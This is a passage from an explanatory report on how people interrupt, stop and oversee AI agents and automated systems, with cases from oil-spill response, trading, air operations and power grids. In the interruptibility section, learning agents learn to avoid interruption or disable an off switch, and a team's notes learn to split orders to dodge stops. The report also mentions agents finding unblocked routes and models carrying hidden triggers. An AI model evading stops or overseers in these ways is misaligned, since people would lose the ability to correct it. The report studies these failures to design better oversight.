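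Suppose the agents send a wrong order every two minutes. If the officer takes 30 minutes to notice and three to give the command, and the command takes effect a minute later, the agents send 17 wrong orders. Halving the time to give the command would prevent about one of them, while halving the time to notice would prevent seven or eight.

A stop command also can't recall orders that an agent has already sent. If the officer stops the planning agent, three of its orders may still be waiting at the logistics agent and a fourth in the service that sends messages to the boats. The software therefore has to check orders at the last point before they reach a boat. One way is to label every order with the number of the plan it belongs to. A stop raises the current plan number, and the final check blocks any order with a lower number.

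Stopping an agent can also disrupt the agents that depend on it. The planning agent may wait for a booking that never comes, or assume the stopped agent has crashed and give the job to another agent, which sends out the same boom again. The shared memory should record that a person stopped the task, so that the other agents neither wait for it nor restart it.

Some actions are dangerous to interrupt. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a boat that drops its tow line leaves 200 metres of boom drifting in front of the ferry. Stopping software partway through a transaction can also do harm. If it has cancelled one skimmer but not yet booked the replacement, the team has neither.

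Designers need to decide in advance how each kind of action ends when a person interrupts it. The software can finish the action, reverse it, or hold it in a temporarily safe state, as when a drone circles until its battery runs low. These endings also have to be safe in combination, since it is unsafe for ten drones to return to the same landing pad at once.

While the officer directs the boats by radio, the agents have no record of the orders unless someone enters them. The officer, who may be out of practice, has to do this on top of the manual work. Before handing back control, the officer can have the agents list the position of every boat and boom, then check the list against the crews' reports. Returning one function at a time keeps the agents from sending their whole backlog in the first minute.

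### Stopping one agent, one function or everything

| What stops | What keeps running | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, such as the logistics agent | All the other agents | One agent is clearly at fault | Another agent takes over its task |
| One function, such as boat orders from any agent | Forecasts, rankings and planning | The harm is visible but its source isn't | The stop also blocks orders that would repair the damage |
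| The whole system | Only actions already under way | Nobody can tell how far the problem has spread | The officer loses the forecasts as well |

In the ferry channel, the officer should stop the function that issues boom orders. The officer can't tell from the pilot's call which agent made the mistake, and stopping all boom orders works whichever agent it was. It also leaves the officer with the drift forecast, which is most useful when someone has to direct the boats by hand. The stop must exempt the officer's own orders, or the officer can't tell the boats to remove the boom.

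A full stop is the easiest kind to explain and test, and some financial regulators require trading firms to have one. But its cost can make people hesitate to use it. Suppose the possible harm is $100,000 and a stop would prevent all of it. A full stop that costs $50,000 in lost work is worthwhile on average only when the officer is more than 50 per cent sure that something is wrong. A function stop that costs $1,000 is worthwhile above 1 per cent, so the officer can use it on a suspicion and investigate afterwards.

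### Stops that don't depend on the agents

A message that tells agents to stop works only if they comply, and an agent may miss it, misread it or have a plan that conflicts with it. Taking away the agents' means of acting is more reliable. Software between the agents and their tools can refuse every boat order, as in the design by Luo and Leon-Garcia, or an administrator can cancel the agents' password for the ordering system.

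Cheng and Cheng propose moving human oversight from the agents' own programs into a shared component. When each program contains its own approval steps, developers write the same logic many times and the rules become inconsistent. With a shared component, an organisation can set its limits once, and the component finds the right person, delivers the request and returns the answer.

This separation alone doesn't guarantee that the agent stops. In Cheng and Cheng's design, when the agent's workflow reaches a decision that meets certain conditions, it sends a request to the component. If the workflow never sends the request, nobody reviews the decision. The component therefore needs to work with software that blocks any unapproved action, whether or not the agent requested approval.

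Cheng and Cheng also suggest using the component's records to adjust the agents' authority. Frequent overrides may mean that the agents need tighter limits, while repeated approvals may mean that a decision is safe to automate. Approvals are much weaker evidence than overrides, because people may also approve dangerous actions, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

Enforcement outside the agents covers only the routes that someone thought to block, and an agent may find another, as in the tests by Ji and colleagues. The blocking software can also lose contact with the officer. One remedy is a permission that expires unless the officer's console renews it, say every five minutes. If the console fails, the agents can no longer send orders, which is safe for new bookings but not for a boat that needs its next instruction to avoid a sandbank.

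### Saving the work so that it can resume

If a person needs two hours to decide, the program has to keep its place, even if the computer restarts in the meantime. LangGraph, a software framework for building agent workflows as graphs, has a function for this called "interrupt". The documentation by its developer, LangChain, describes the sequence:

1. The program calls the function at the point where it needs a person.
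2. LangGraph saves the current state under an identifier, the thread ID, and passes the question on.
3. The program waits, indefinitely if necessary.
4. When the answer arrives, the program resumes with the same thread ID, and the function returns the answer as its result.

*Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about company policy. Someone asks whether the company can dismiss an employee immediately for expense fraud. The program drafts an answer, rates the risk as high and pauses. A reviewer sees the draft, the rating and the relevant policy passages, then approves or corrects the answer, and the program records the decision. The program needs a saved state to continue the case after the pause. If it didn't pause, it could mark a case as completed even though a reviewer would have rejected the answer.

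The most important detail is that LangGraph resumes by restarting the whole node, the step that contains the question, rather than continuing from the line where it stopped. Suppose one node books a boat, asks the officer whether to send it, and then sends it. When the officer answers, the node starts again and books a second boat.

LangChain therefore recommends putting such actions after the question or in a separate node. Another option is to make them idempotent, so that repeating them changes nothing. A booking with a fixed reference number is idempotent if the supplier's system accepts each number only once.

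LangGraph can also match an answer to the wrong question, because when one node asks several questions, it matches the answers by order. Suppose the officer says yes to moving the boats, and when the node restarts, it skips that question because the boats have already moved. The saved "yes" then goes to the next question, which might be whether to spray dispersant. When parallel branches each ask a question, every question has its own identifier, so the program can send each answer to the right one.

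A long pause can make a correct approval obsolete. LangChain recommends that programs look up prices, stock and rules again before they act. At the spill, the officer might wake at seven and approve a plan made at three, though the tide has since turned. The software should recheck the plan's assumptions and send the officer a new question if they no longer hold.

LangGraph's interrupt suits planned checkpoints better than emergencies, because the program pauses only where a developer put the call. An emergency stop can come halfway through a node, after a boat has left but before the program has recorded its departure. The last saved state would then still show the boat in harbour, so the officer has to correct the record before the agents resume.

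### Takeover by the person or a request from the agent

A planned pause requires someone to know in advance where trouble will occur. Otherwise, either the person has to notice the trouble and step in, or the agent has to notice it and ask for help. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of 436 tasks in professional software, compares the two. In the first, an expert watches the agent live, takes control after a serious error or before an irreversible one, fixes the problem and hands back control. In the second, the agent can call for help and say what it needs, and the expert does only that.

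The comparison tested one agent at a time, only on tasks in VS Code, a code editor. Each basic task involves a single VS Code function, and the longer tasks combine several steps.

| Model and tasks | Success alone | With takeover | With requests for help | Human work per task, with takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, basic | 55.6% | 100% | 55.6% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, longer | 26.7% | 73.3% | 33.3% | 48 seconds |
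| Qwen2.5-VL, basic | 38.9% | 100% | 38.9% | 21 seconds |
| Qwen2.5-VL, longer | 6.7% | 66.7% | 13.3% | 62 seconds |

Takeover worked far better because the agents hardly ever asked for help. Neither model asked on the basic tasks. On the longer ones, GPT-5 asked about 0.3 times per task and Qwen2.5-VL about 0.2 times. The percentages fit a test with 18 basic and 15 longer tasks. If those were the numbers, the option to ask helped each model complete exactly one more task.

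The success of takeover seems less impressive given how long it took. Across all 13 programs in the benchmark, people needed about 15 seconds to do a basic task and 83 seconds to do a longer one. The experts spent about as long correcting a basic task as a person would normally need to do the whole task, and over half as long correcting a longer one. They also had to watch throughout, and the correction times don't include this. The comparison is rough because VS Code tasks may take longer than the average.

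Handing back control was also unusually simple, because everything the expert had changed was on the screen and the agent read the screen before its next step. An agent at the spill has no single screen that shows when a crew has moved a boom by hand.

Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at asking for help. But an officer with five agents can't watch each of them as closely as these experts watched one, and if the agents rarely ask for help, someone else has to find most of their failures.

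### When the person doesn't answer in time

A request for help does nothing if the officer is asleep. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe studied this problem in a system called Electric Elves (*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2011, first appeared in 2002). Each member of a research group had a software agent, named Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk.

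The first version of the agent learned from examples when to ask its user for a decision. It then waited indefinitely for the answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The researchers added a fixed limit of five minutes, after which the agent decided on its own. One agent then mistakenly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time had run out. Another agent, following a learned rule, postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

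Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a planned sequence of transfers. In H(5)A, the human has five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A third kind of step, D, changes the team's schedule to allow more time for the decision. In HDA, for instance, the agent asks its user, postpones the meeting if there is no reply, and decides by itself if there is still none.

The value of a time limit T, for a sequence that ends with the agent, is:

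Value(T) = ∫₀ᵀ p(t) (Q_H − W(t)) dt + (1 − P(T)) (Q_A − W(T))

Q_H is the value of the human's decision and Q_A that of the agent's. W(t) is the cost of having waited until time t, p(t) describes how likely a reply is at that time, and P(T) is the chance of a reply before the limit. The first part covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers the case in which the agent has to decide. Setting the derivative to zero gives a simple rule for the best limit:

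Cost of one more minute = chance of a reply in that minute × (Q_H − Q_A)

Suppose two boats could go to either the estuary or the marina, and the officer's choice is worth $1,000 more than the agents' on average. The officer is at a desk and takes five minutes to reply on average, so the chance of a reply is about 20 per cent per minute, and waiting another minute is worth about $200. The cost of waiting rises faster as the oil approaches. After t minutes it totals 10t² dollars, so another minute costs about 20t dollars, which reaches $200 at ten minutes.

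| Time limit | Chance of a reply in time | Gain from the officer's choice | Cost of waiting | Net gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 63% | $632 | $132 | $500 |
| 10 minutes | 86% | $865 | $297 | $568 |
| 20 minutes | 98% | $982 | $454 | $528 |
| No limit | 100% | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |

The exact limit matters little while the officer is at the desk. If the officer is out and takes an hour to reply on average, waiting another minute is worth only about $17, and the best limit falls to 50 seconds. Keeping the ten-minute limit would then do about $740 worse than letting the agents act immediately. Reply times in Electric Elves also varied too much for one fixed limit, from about five minutes at a workstation to an hour on a handheld device and two days for a decision about giving a talk.

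Buying time can help if it costs little enough. Suppose the ten minutes are up, and the agents can spend $200 on fuel to send the boats to a point between the two sites, which resets the waiting cost. With the officer at the desk, ten more minutes would be worth $568, so the team would be $368 better off than if the agents acted now. Scerri and colleagues found that the benefit of buying time depends on the case. In their model of a small meeting, postponing the meeting raised the value only from 41.9 to 42.05 when the user was in the office, and lowered it from 31.4 to 28.0 when the user was away from the department.

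A time limit is useful only when each minute of waiting does more harm than the one before. If every minute does the same harm and the chance of a reply stays constant, the tenth minute of waiting is as worthwhile as the first. The agents should then either leave the decision with the officer permanently or never ask.

Ten people used the improved system between June and December 2000. It monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users, the agents made at least half of the postponements themselves. None of the earlier serious mistakes happened again. But there was no control group, and the stakes were low. People also adapted to the agents, and some came to meetings a minute or two early so that their agent wouldn't report them as late.

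The calculation depends on someone putting a value on the agents' mistakes, which is hard when a mistake could poison the shellfish beds. Scerri and colleagues let users forbid certain actions even when the calculation favored them. Some users, for example, barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime. In the dispersant case, the officer could set a rule that the aircraft stays on the ground when time runs out.

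### What interruptions teach agents that learn

Agents that learn from rewards may treat a person's interruptions as part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person switches it off and carries it indoors, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward outside to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended because the outdoor work is more important.

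A robot could also learn to disable the switch if it expects to gain points by carrying on, or to get itself switched off if it expects to lose them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test environment with an off switch for this problem. The aim is an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it learns the behaviour that would be best if no one ever interrupted it again. Whether it does depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a standard method, updates the estimated value of an action like this:

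New estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of the best next action)

Here α is the learning speed, and γ is the weight given to later rewards. The formula uses the best next action, even if a person forced the robot to do something else. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot actually took next. If the next step is worth 1 when the robot carries a box and 0 when a person carries the robot, Q-learning uses 1, while Sarsa averages 0.5 over dry and wet days. Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible under certain conditions, and Sarsa needs a small change to become so. Langlois and Everitt (2021) likewise found in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that some common methods completely ignore changes to their actions, while others avoid, to varying degrees, changes that reduce their reward.

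The proof requires a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every situation. Constant interruptions could prevent that, so in the proof the agent sometimes ignores the button, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. If that probability is 1/log(t) after t steps, which is one permitted schedule, the agent would ignore about 14 per cent of presses at step 1,000 and 7 per cent at step one million. Other permitted schedules give lower figures, but an emergency stop has to work every time, and a stop that always works in some situations can prevent the agent from learning the best behaviour.

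The problem is harder with several learning agents, because each can also learn from interruptions to the others. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, for fear of a crash, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely. Adam's brakes still work, but he can't use them safely when he sees snow on the road.

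Their definition for teams has two requirements. The agents must keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely, and what an agent learns from a given action in a given situation must not depend on how often people interrupt. If every agent can see what all the others do, a method such as Q-learning meets both requirements, provided the agents explore enough. An agent that sees only its own actions can't tell whether another agent chose an action or a person forced it.

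El Mhamdi and colleagues show this with a game in which two agents score a point only when they pick the same number, 0 or 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 but picks 0 in 10 per cent of rounds to explore. If a person intervenes in 90 per cent of rounds and forces it to pick 1, it picks 0 in only 1 per cent of all rounds. The first agent then learns that picking 0 scores even less often than before, although the rules of the game haven't changed.

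The remedy is to signal all the agents whenever anyone interrupts one of them, and to exclude those steps from learning. This leaves a large team with few steps to learn from. If people interrupt each agent independently in 5 per cent of steps, ten agents can learn from 60 per cent of the steps (0.95¹⁰), and fifty agents from only 8 per cent. The software must also not choose which steps to delete by their outcome. If it deleted only the steps that ended in a collision, for example, the agents would learn that collisions never happen.

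These proofs cover agents that store their estimates in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues leave neural networks, which nearly all current agents use, to later work. They suspect that a network may learn too much from the situations that interruptions put it in.

LLM agents usually don't retrain while they work, but a team that keeps notes from one job to the next could develop a similar habit. After a few stops, the notes might include the advice "Orders over 300 metres get stopped, so send two of 150". Hiding every override from the agents would prevent this, but would also hide the good reasons for some overrides. The officer could instead add the reason for a stop to the plan as a rule, such as "No boom in the ferry channel", and keep the stop itself out of the agents' notes.

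## How trading, air operations and critical infrastructure strike the balance

The officer at the oil spill has minutes or hours for most decisions, which leaves time for a checkpoint or an override. A trading program may send thousands of orders in the time a person takes to read one request, and a power grid can fail within seconds. Trading firms, air forces and operators of critical infrastructure (essential services such as electricity and water) therefore place people at different points in the work.

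| | Who sets the strategy | Where people approve | What the override is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | People, or programs that people have authorised | Before a program goes live | Cancel open orders and disconnect |
| Air operations | The commander, with plans drafted by staff or software | When they choose a plan and authorise force | Reject the plan or call the aircraft back |
| Critical infrastructure | The operator, within legal and technical limits | Before they restore or rearrange a service | Take manual control |

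### Trading: approve the program, limit the orders

The fastest trading programs react to a price change in microseconds, too quickly for a person to approve individual orders. Instead, people choose or approve the strategy and set software-enforced limits in advance, and they keep the power to stop the program. They are in the loop for the strategy and, at best, on the loop for the orders.

EU law sets out duties for this arrangement. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) distinguishes programs that decide what to buy or sell from programs that send the orders to carry out those decisions, which is close to the line between strategy and execution. Firms must test and authorise both kinds, except for programs whose decisions people carry out by hand.

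| When | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before a program goes live | Have a person named by senior management authorise it, and set limits on orders, positions, and the number of securities and trading venues |
| Before each order | Block orders with unusual prices or sizes, and cap the number of messages |
| After a set number of repeated executions | Switch the program off automatically until a designated member of staff switches it on again |
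| During trading | Watch all activity live, with alerts within five seconds |
| In an emergency | Cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Every year | Review the system and test it at twice the highest volumes of the past six months |

Under the limit on repeated executions, a program that has been switched off stays off until someone turns it back on. This reverses the common default, in which agents act unless someone objects. A firm can accept the wait because a missed trade usually costs far less than a runaway program.

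The trader in charge and a risk function must both watch the trading live. The risk function doesn't report to the trader and can challenge them. This independence matters because a trader who profits from a strategy has a reason to let it run longer. A firm may send an order that its software has blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

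The emergency cancellation, which the regulation calls "kill functionality", covers only unexecuted orders, so completed trades stay on the firm's books. To use it selectively, the firm must know which program, trader or client sent each order. The firm also needs a written policy on when to use the function, and a way to shut a program down without disrupting the market.

A system such as QuantEvolve could search for strategies freely under these rules, because a program needs authorisation only when it will lead to orders. But if the system substantially revised a live strategy every night, someone would have to authorise the change every morning.

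The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), known as Rule 15c3-5, focuses on the last point before an order reaches the market. It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their controls must stop orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as erroneous orders, such as duplicates or orders outside set prices and sizes. The firm must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

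### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, about a year after Rule 15c3-5 came into force, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million. The broker handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the events, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

The fault was in SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, and not in anyone's choice of trading strategy. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

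In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, reusing a yes/no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight SMARS servers. On the eighth, the setting still switched on Power Peg.

| When | What happened | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| From 27 July | The technician misses one server | A check by a second technician |
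| 1 August, 8:01 | Knight's system starts sending staff emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", 97 in all before the market opens | Treating the emails as alerts, since staff generally didn't read them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and senior staff see large positions building up | A limit that blocks further orders |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the cause while SMARS keeps trading | A rule on when to disconnect SMARS |
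| During the search | Staff remove the new code from the seven servers that work | Stopping SMARS before trying to repair it |

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the most recent change, a reasonable first guess when a program goes wrong after an update. This made the problem worse, because only the new code had kept Power Peg from starting on those seven servers, and without it the servers began to send runaway orders too. In total, 212 customer orders turned into four million trades in 154 stocks.

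Knight's staff completed the first step of an override, noticing the problem, almost at once, but they didn't know what to stop. The unwanted trades were accumulating in an account that also held positions from other sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have worked without a diagnosis, just as stopping all boom orders works before the officer knows which agent is at fault.

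An automatic limit would have been faster still. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. The screen staff used to watch positions didn't display the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion it hadn't meant to sell, or about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a working $2 million limit might have stopped the trading after roughly one second. An alert within five seconds, as EU law requires, would have come after about 7,400 trades, and each further minute before someone acted would have cost about $10 million. These figures are averages over the whole 45 minutes, and the trading may have started more slowly. A limit that low might also have stopped legitimate trading on ordinary days.

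The US rule did not prevent the loss. Before it took effect, Knight reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied, but the review didn't consider what would happen if SMARS itself failed. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data. It fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could also send bad orders. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) describes as the first enforcement action under the rule.

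### Funds with time to think

Funds that hold investments for weeks or months have time for a person to take part in each decision. *Algorithmic Trading vs Human-Led Strategies*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reviews recent evidence on whether this helps. Over very short periods, fast programs earn better returns for the risk they take. Over longer periods, which approach does better depends on the market. Systematic funds, which follow fixed rules, tended to limit losses in recent downturns, while discretionary managers, who use their own judgement, gained more in the recoveries.

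The paper proposes a hybrid in which programs supply speed and consistency while people judge when the market has changed. But someone has to recognise the change as it happens. Suppose the rules lose 10 per cent in a downturn and gain 10 per cent in the recovery, while the managers lose 20 per cent and then gain 25. Over both periods, the rules lose 1 per cent and the managers break even. A fund that follows the rules on the way down and the managers on the way up gains 12.5 per cent. One that does the reverse loses 12 per cent, which is worse than following either throughout, and one that picks at random roughly breaks even on average.

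Comparing systematic and discretionary funds is also an imperfect test of the modes, because people usually write a systematic fund's rules and discretionary managers use software too. Investors and managers choose funds that suit them, so other differences between the funds may explain part of the pattern.

### Air operations: software drafts the plan

An air force planning a mission has more time than a trading program. The commander states the intent, staff draft several courses of action (plans for achieving it), and the commander or a delegated officer chooses one. In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), to test software for drafting these plans.

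| | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, speed | About 19 minutes | Under a minute |
| DASH 3, usable plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

The Air Force says that software made planning seven times faster in DASH 1 without adding mistakes. DASH 2 covered a narrower decision, finding the best available weapon for a given target. The speeds in the table come from Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that not all of the software's plans were completely viable. The errors were subtle, such as a sensor that didn't suit the weather, and these are the hardest for a reviewer to catch.

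The Department of War's official account, *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), is more favourable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. Both accounts can be true, since people also draft plans that wouldn't work. But matching people is a modest achievement if their accuracy was anywhere near the 48 per cent later found in DASH 3.

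The speed also shifts officers' work from drafting solutions to checking them. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Of one tool's recommendations, 70 per cent were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 solutions are faulty, and at 90 per cent, 30 are. Checking 300 solutions at one minute each would take an officer five hours. The software therefore has to narrow the list before a person sees it, so it makes much of the choice.

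### How far to trust the DASH 3 figures

DASH 3 took place in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British personnel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report by Henley, gives the figures in the table. They compare the best of several tools with typical human performance, which favours the software. The report also has a minor inconsistency, as it describes the software as up to 90 per cent faster, but a cut from 19 minutes to less than one is about 95 per cent.

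Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel, and put participants under time pressure. Most participants knew air operations best, and one had only two years' training. They had to take in about 20 pages of new material shortly beforehand and often forgot or misremembered it, while the best tools retained all of it.

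The tools had help that the people didn't. The company behind the 97 per cent result had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. In a real operation, someone would have to do this while the situation changed. Drafting plans is also only one of 13 steps in producing an order that a unit can carry out. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for use.

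The experiment also didn't fully test the weakness General Claude had described. The simulation couldn't fully include the weather, so people added effects such as a closed airfield by hand. A tool could therefore score well in DASH 3 and still choose the wrong sensor for fog.

None of the published figures measures how often people catch the software's bad plans, which matters most if people are to make the final choice. Participants' trust in the tools rose during DASH 3. One lieutenant called some of the results "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. If 97 per cent of plans are usable, a reviewer sees a bad one only about once in 33 plans. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people who rarely see a fault may stop looking for it.

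### Human judgement over the use of force

Once someone has chosen a plan, the weapons fall under a different rule, the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version. It requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot. It classifies weapons by the operator's role, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets by itself. If it is operator-supervised, a person watches it and can stop it. With an autonomous weapon, people may therefore exercise their judgement before launch, when they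 choose the area, time and type of target.

According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons all have the same duty of care and must follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Commanders therefore can't shift blame to the machine, but this duty doesn't give them more time to stop it.

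The 2023 text may soon be replaced, or may already have been, so it is worth checking for a newer version before relying on it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions instead of a complete rewrite.

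In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a fast update shortened testing, sped up deployment or made it harder for commanders and operators to use their judgement. Shorter testing matters most for weapons that nobody supervises after launch, because testing is one of the last chances to find a fault.

CSIS also points out that software can shape an attack without being part of a weapon. It proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Tools like those in DASH 2 match weapons to targets but don't fire them. If an officer always approves the first suggestion, the tool effectively decides which weapon strikes which target, and a rule that covers only the missile does not cover that decision.

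Military doctrine is also moving from humans in the loop towards humans on the loop. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes new targeting guidance that foresees systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. The guidance adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. These statements can both be right, since the official was describing current practice and the guidance is about the future, but the official's assurance depends on which decisions count as critical.

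### Critical infrastructure: a mode for each function

A power company can't choose one mode for everything, because some of its decisions take milliseconds and others take days. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, assign modes to functions instead:

| Mode | What the person does | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Sets the safety limits in advance | Balancing a grid within milliseconds, or stopping a failure from spreading |
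| Human on the loop | Watches and can take over | Steady operation and predicting which parts need maintenance |
| Human in the loop | Approves before anything happens | Restoring service or changing how the network connects |
| Human in command | Sets goals, limits and the rules for calling in people | Large failures, cyberwar and disasters |

"Human in command" is a hybrid by level, like the commander's role in HMS-HI's simulated chemical spill. An operator may need all four modes in one day and must be able to switch between them.

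The balance also depends on the sector and its circumstances. Sharma and Pursiainen make human approval the default in hospitals, where a mistake can kill, but accept routine automation in space, where people often can't act in time. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so an operator on Earth who sees a robot rolling towards a ditch is too late to stop it.

The case for keeping people in charge of crises is that AI learns from past data, and a crisis may be unlike anything in that data. A system may then do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Because most other services depend on electricity and communications, one mistake can spread well beyond where it began. An attacker may also have planted a hidden trigger in a model that behaves normally until someone activates the trigger, so a good record doesn't prove the system is safe.

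People aren't reliably better in a crisis, though. Sharma and Pursiainen acknowledge that stress narrows attention and makes mistakes more likely, and that a stream of alerts can overwhelm an operator. They propose simulation training and systems that show only the most relevant information. But if a system's model of the crisis is wrong, it may also select the wrong information to show. The paper relies on earlier literature and reports no test of its scheme. It gives reasons for each assignment but doesn't show that operators who follow the scheme have fewer failures.

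### A power cut in three stages

The British power cut of 9 August 2019 involved a similar division of work. After a lightning strike, an offshore wind farm and a gas power station lost output at almost the same time. The grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, fell to 48.8. At that point, automatic relays cut off about a million customers to keep the rest of the grid from collapsing.

The disconnection that stopped the fall happened automatically at a threshold engineers had set long before, because waiting for a person to approve it could have lost the whole grid. Control-room staff then brought in more generation and decided when the local network companies should reconnect customers, since reconnecting too much demand too early could have caused a second failure. Everyone had power again within about 45 minutes.

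An automatic safeguard can cause trouble for another system. When the grid frequency fell, some commuter trains shut themselves down, and their drivers couldn't restart them. The trains stayed put until a technician arrived, long after the electricity was back.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 is the main law on human oversight of AI in such systems. It treats AI as "high-risk" when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water, or in road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate for the system:

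| The person must be able to | In a grid control room | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice faults | Know that it has never seen two power stations fail at once | The developer doesn't know the limits either |
| Remember that people tend to trust machines too much | Check a forecast that looks routine | Months without a visible error |
| Interpret the output correctly | Tell a forecast overload from a measured one | Both look the same on the screen |
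| Ignore, override or reverse the output | Keep a line open that the system wants to close | The system has already acted |
| Stop the system so that it halts safely | Return to manual control | Nobody on the shift has practised it |

The Act doesn't ban full automation. As Sharma and Pursiainen note, oversight can include built-in limits that the system can't override, and the people in charge need the competence, training and authority to act. A system that balances the grid in milliseconds could therefore comply if it has firm limits and a person can switch it off. Operators can also add simpler safeguards around the AI. For example, a relay that trips at 48.8 hertz follows a fixed rule, isn't AI and keeps working if the AI fails.

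Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how to measure it. A developer can document a stop button and a training course without knowing how many errors an operator would catch. The article doesn't require testing with planted errors, which would provide that number.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, operators depend on older safety rules and their own judgement.

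The Act doesn't settle the matter for air operations or trading, because it excludes systems used only for military purposes and doesn't list stock trading as a high-risk use.

### Time, reversibility and who bears the loss

Three differences could explain why the sectors place people where they do: how much time a decision allows, whether anyone can undo it, and who suffers if it is wrong.

| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the loss? |
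|---|---|---|---|
| Send one share order | Microseconds to seconds | Before it executes, and only rarely afterwards | Mostly the firm, partly other traders |
| Put a new trading program into use | Days | Yes, but few of its completed trades | The same |
| Choose an air plan | Minutes to hours | Until the aircraft strike | Crews, allies and people near the target |
| Let an autonomous weapon attack | Seconds, once it is active | No | People near the target |
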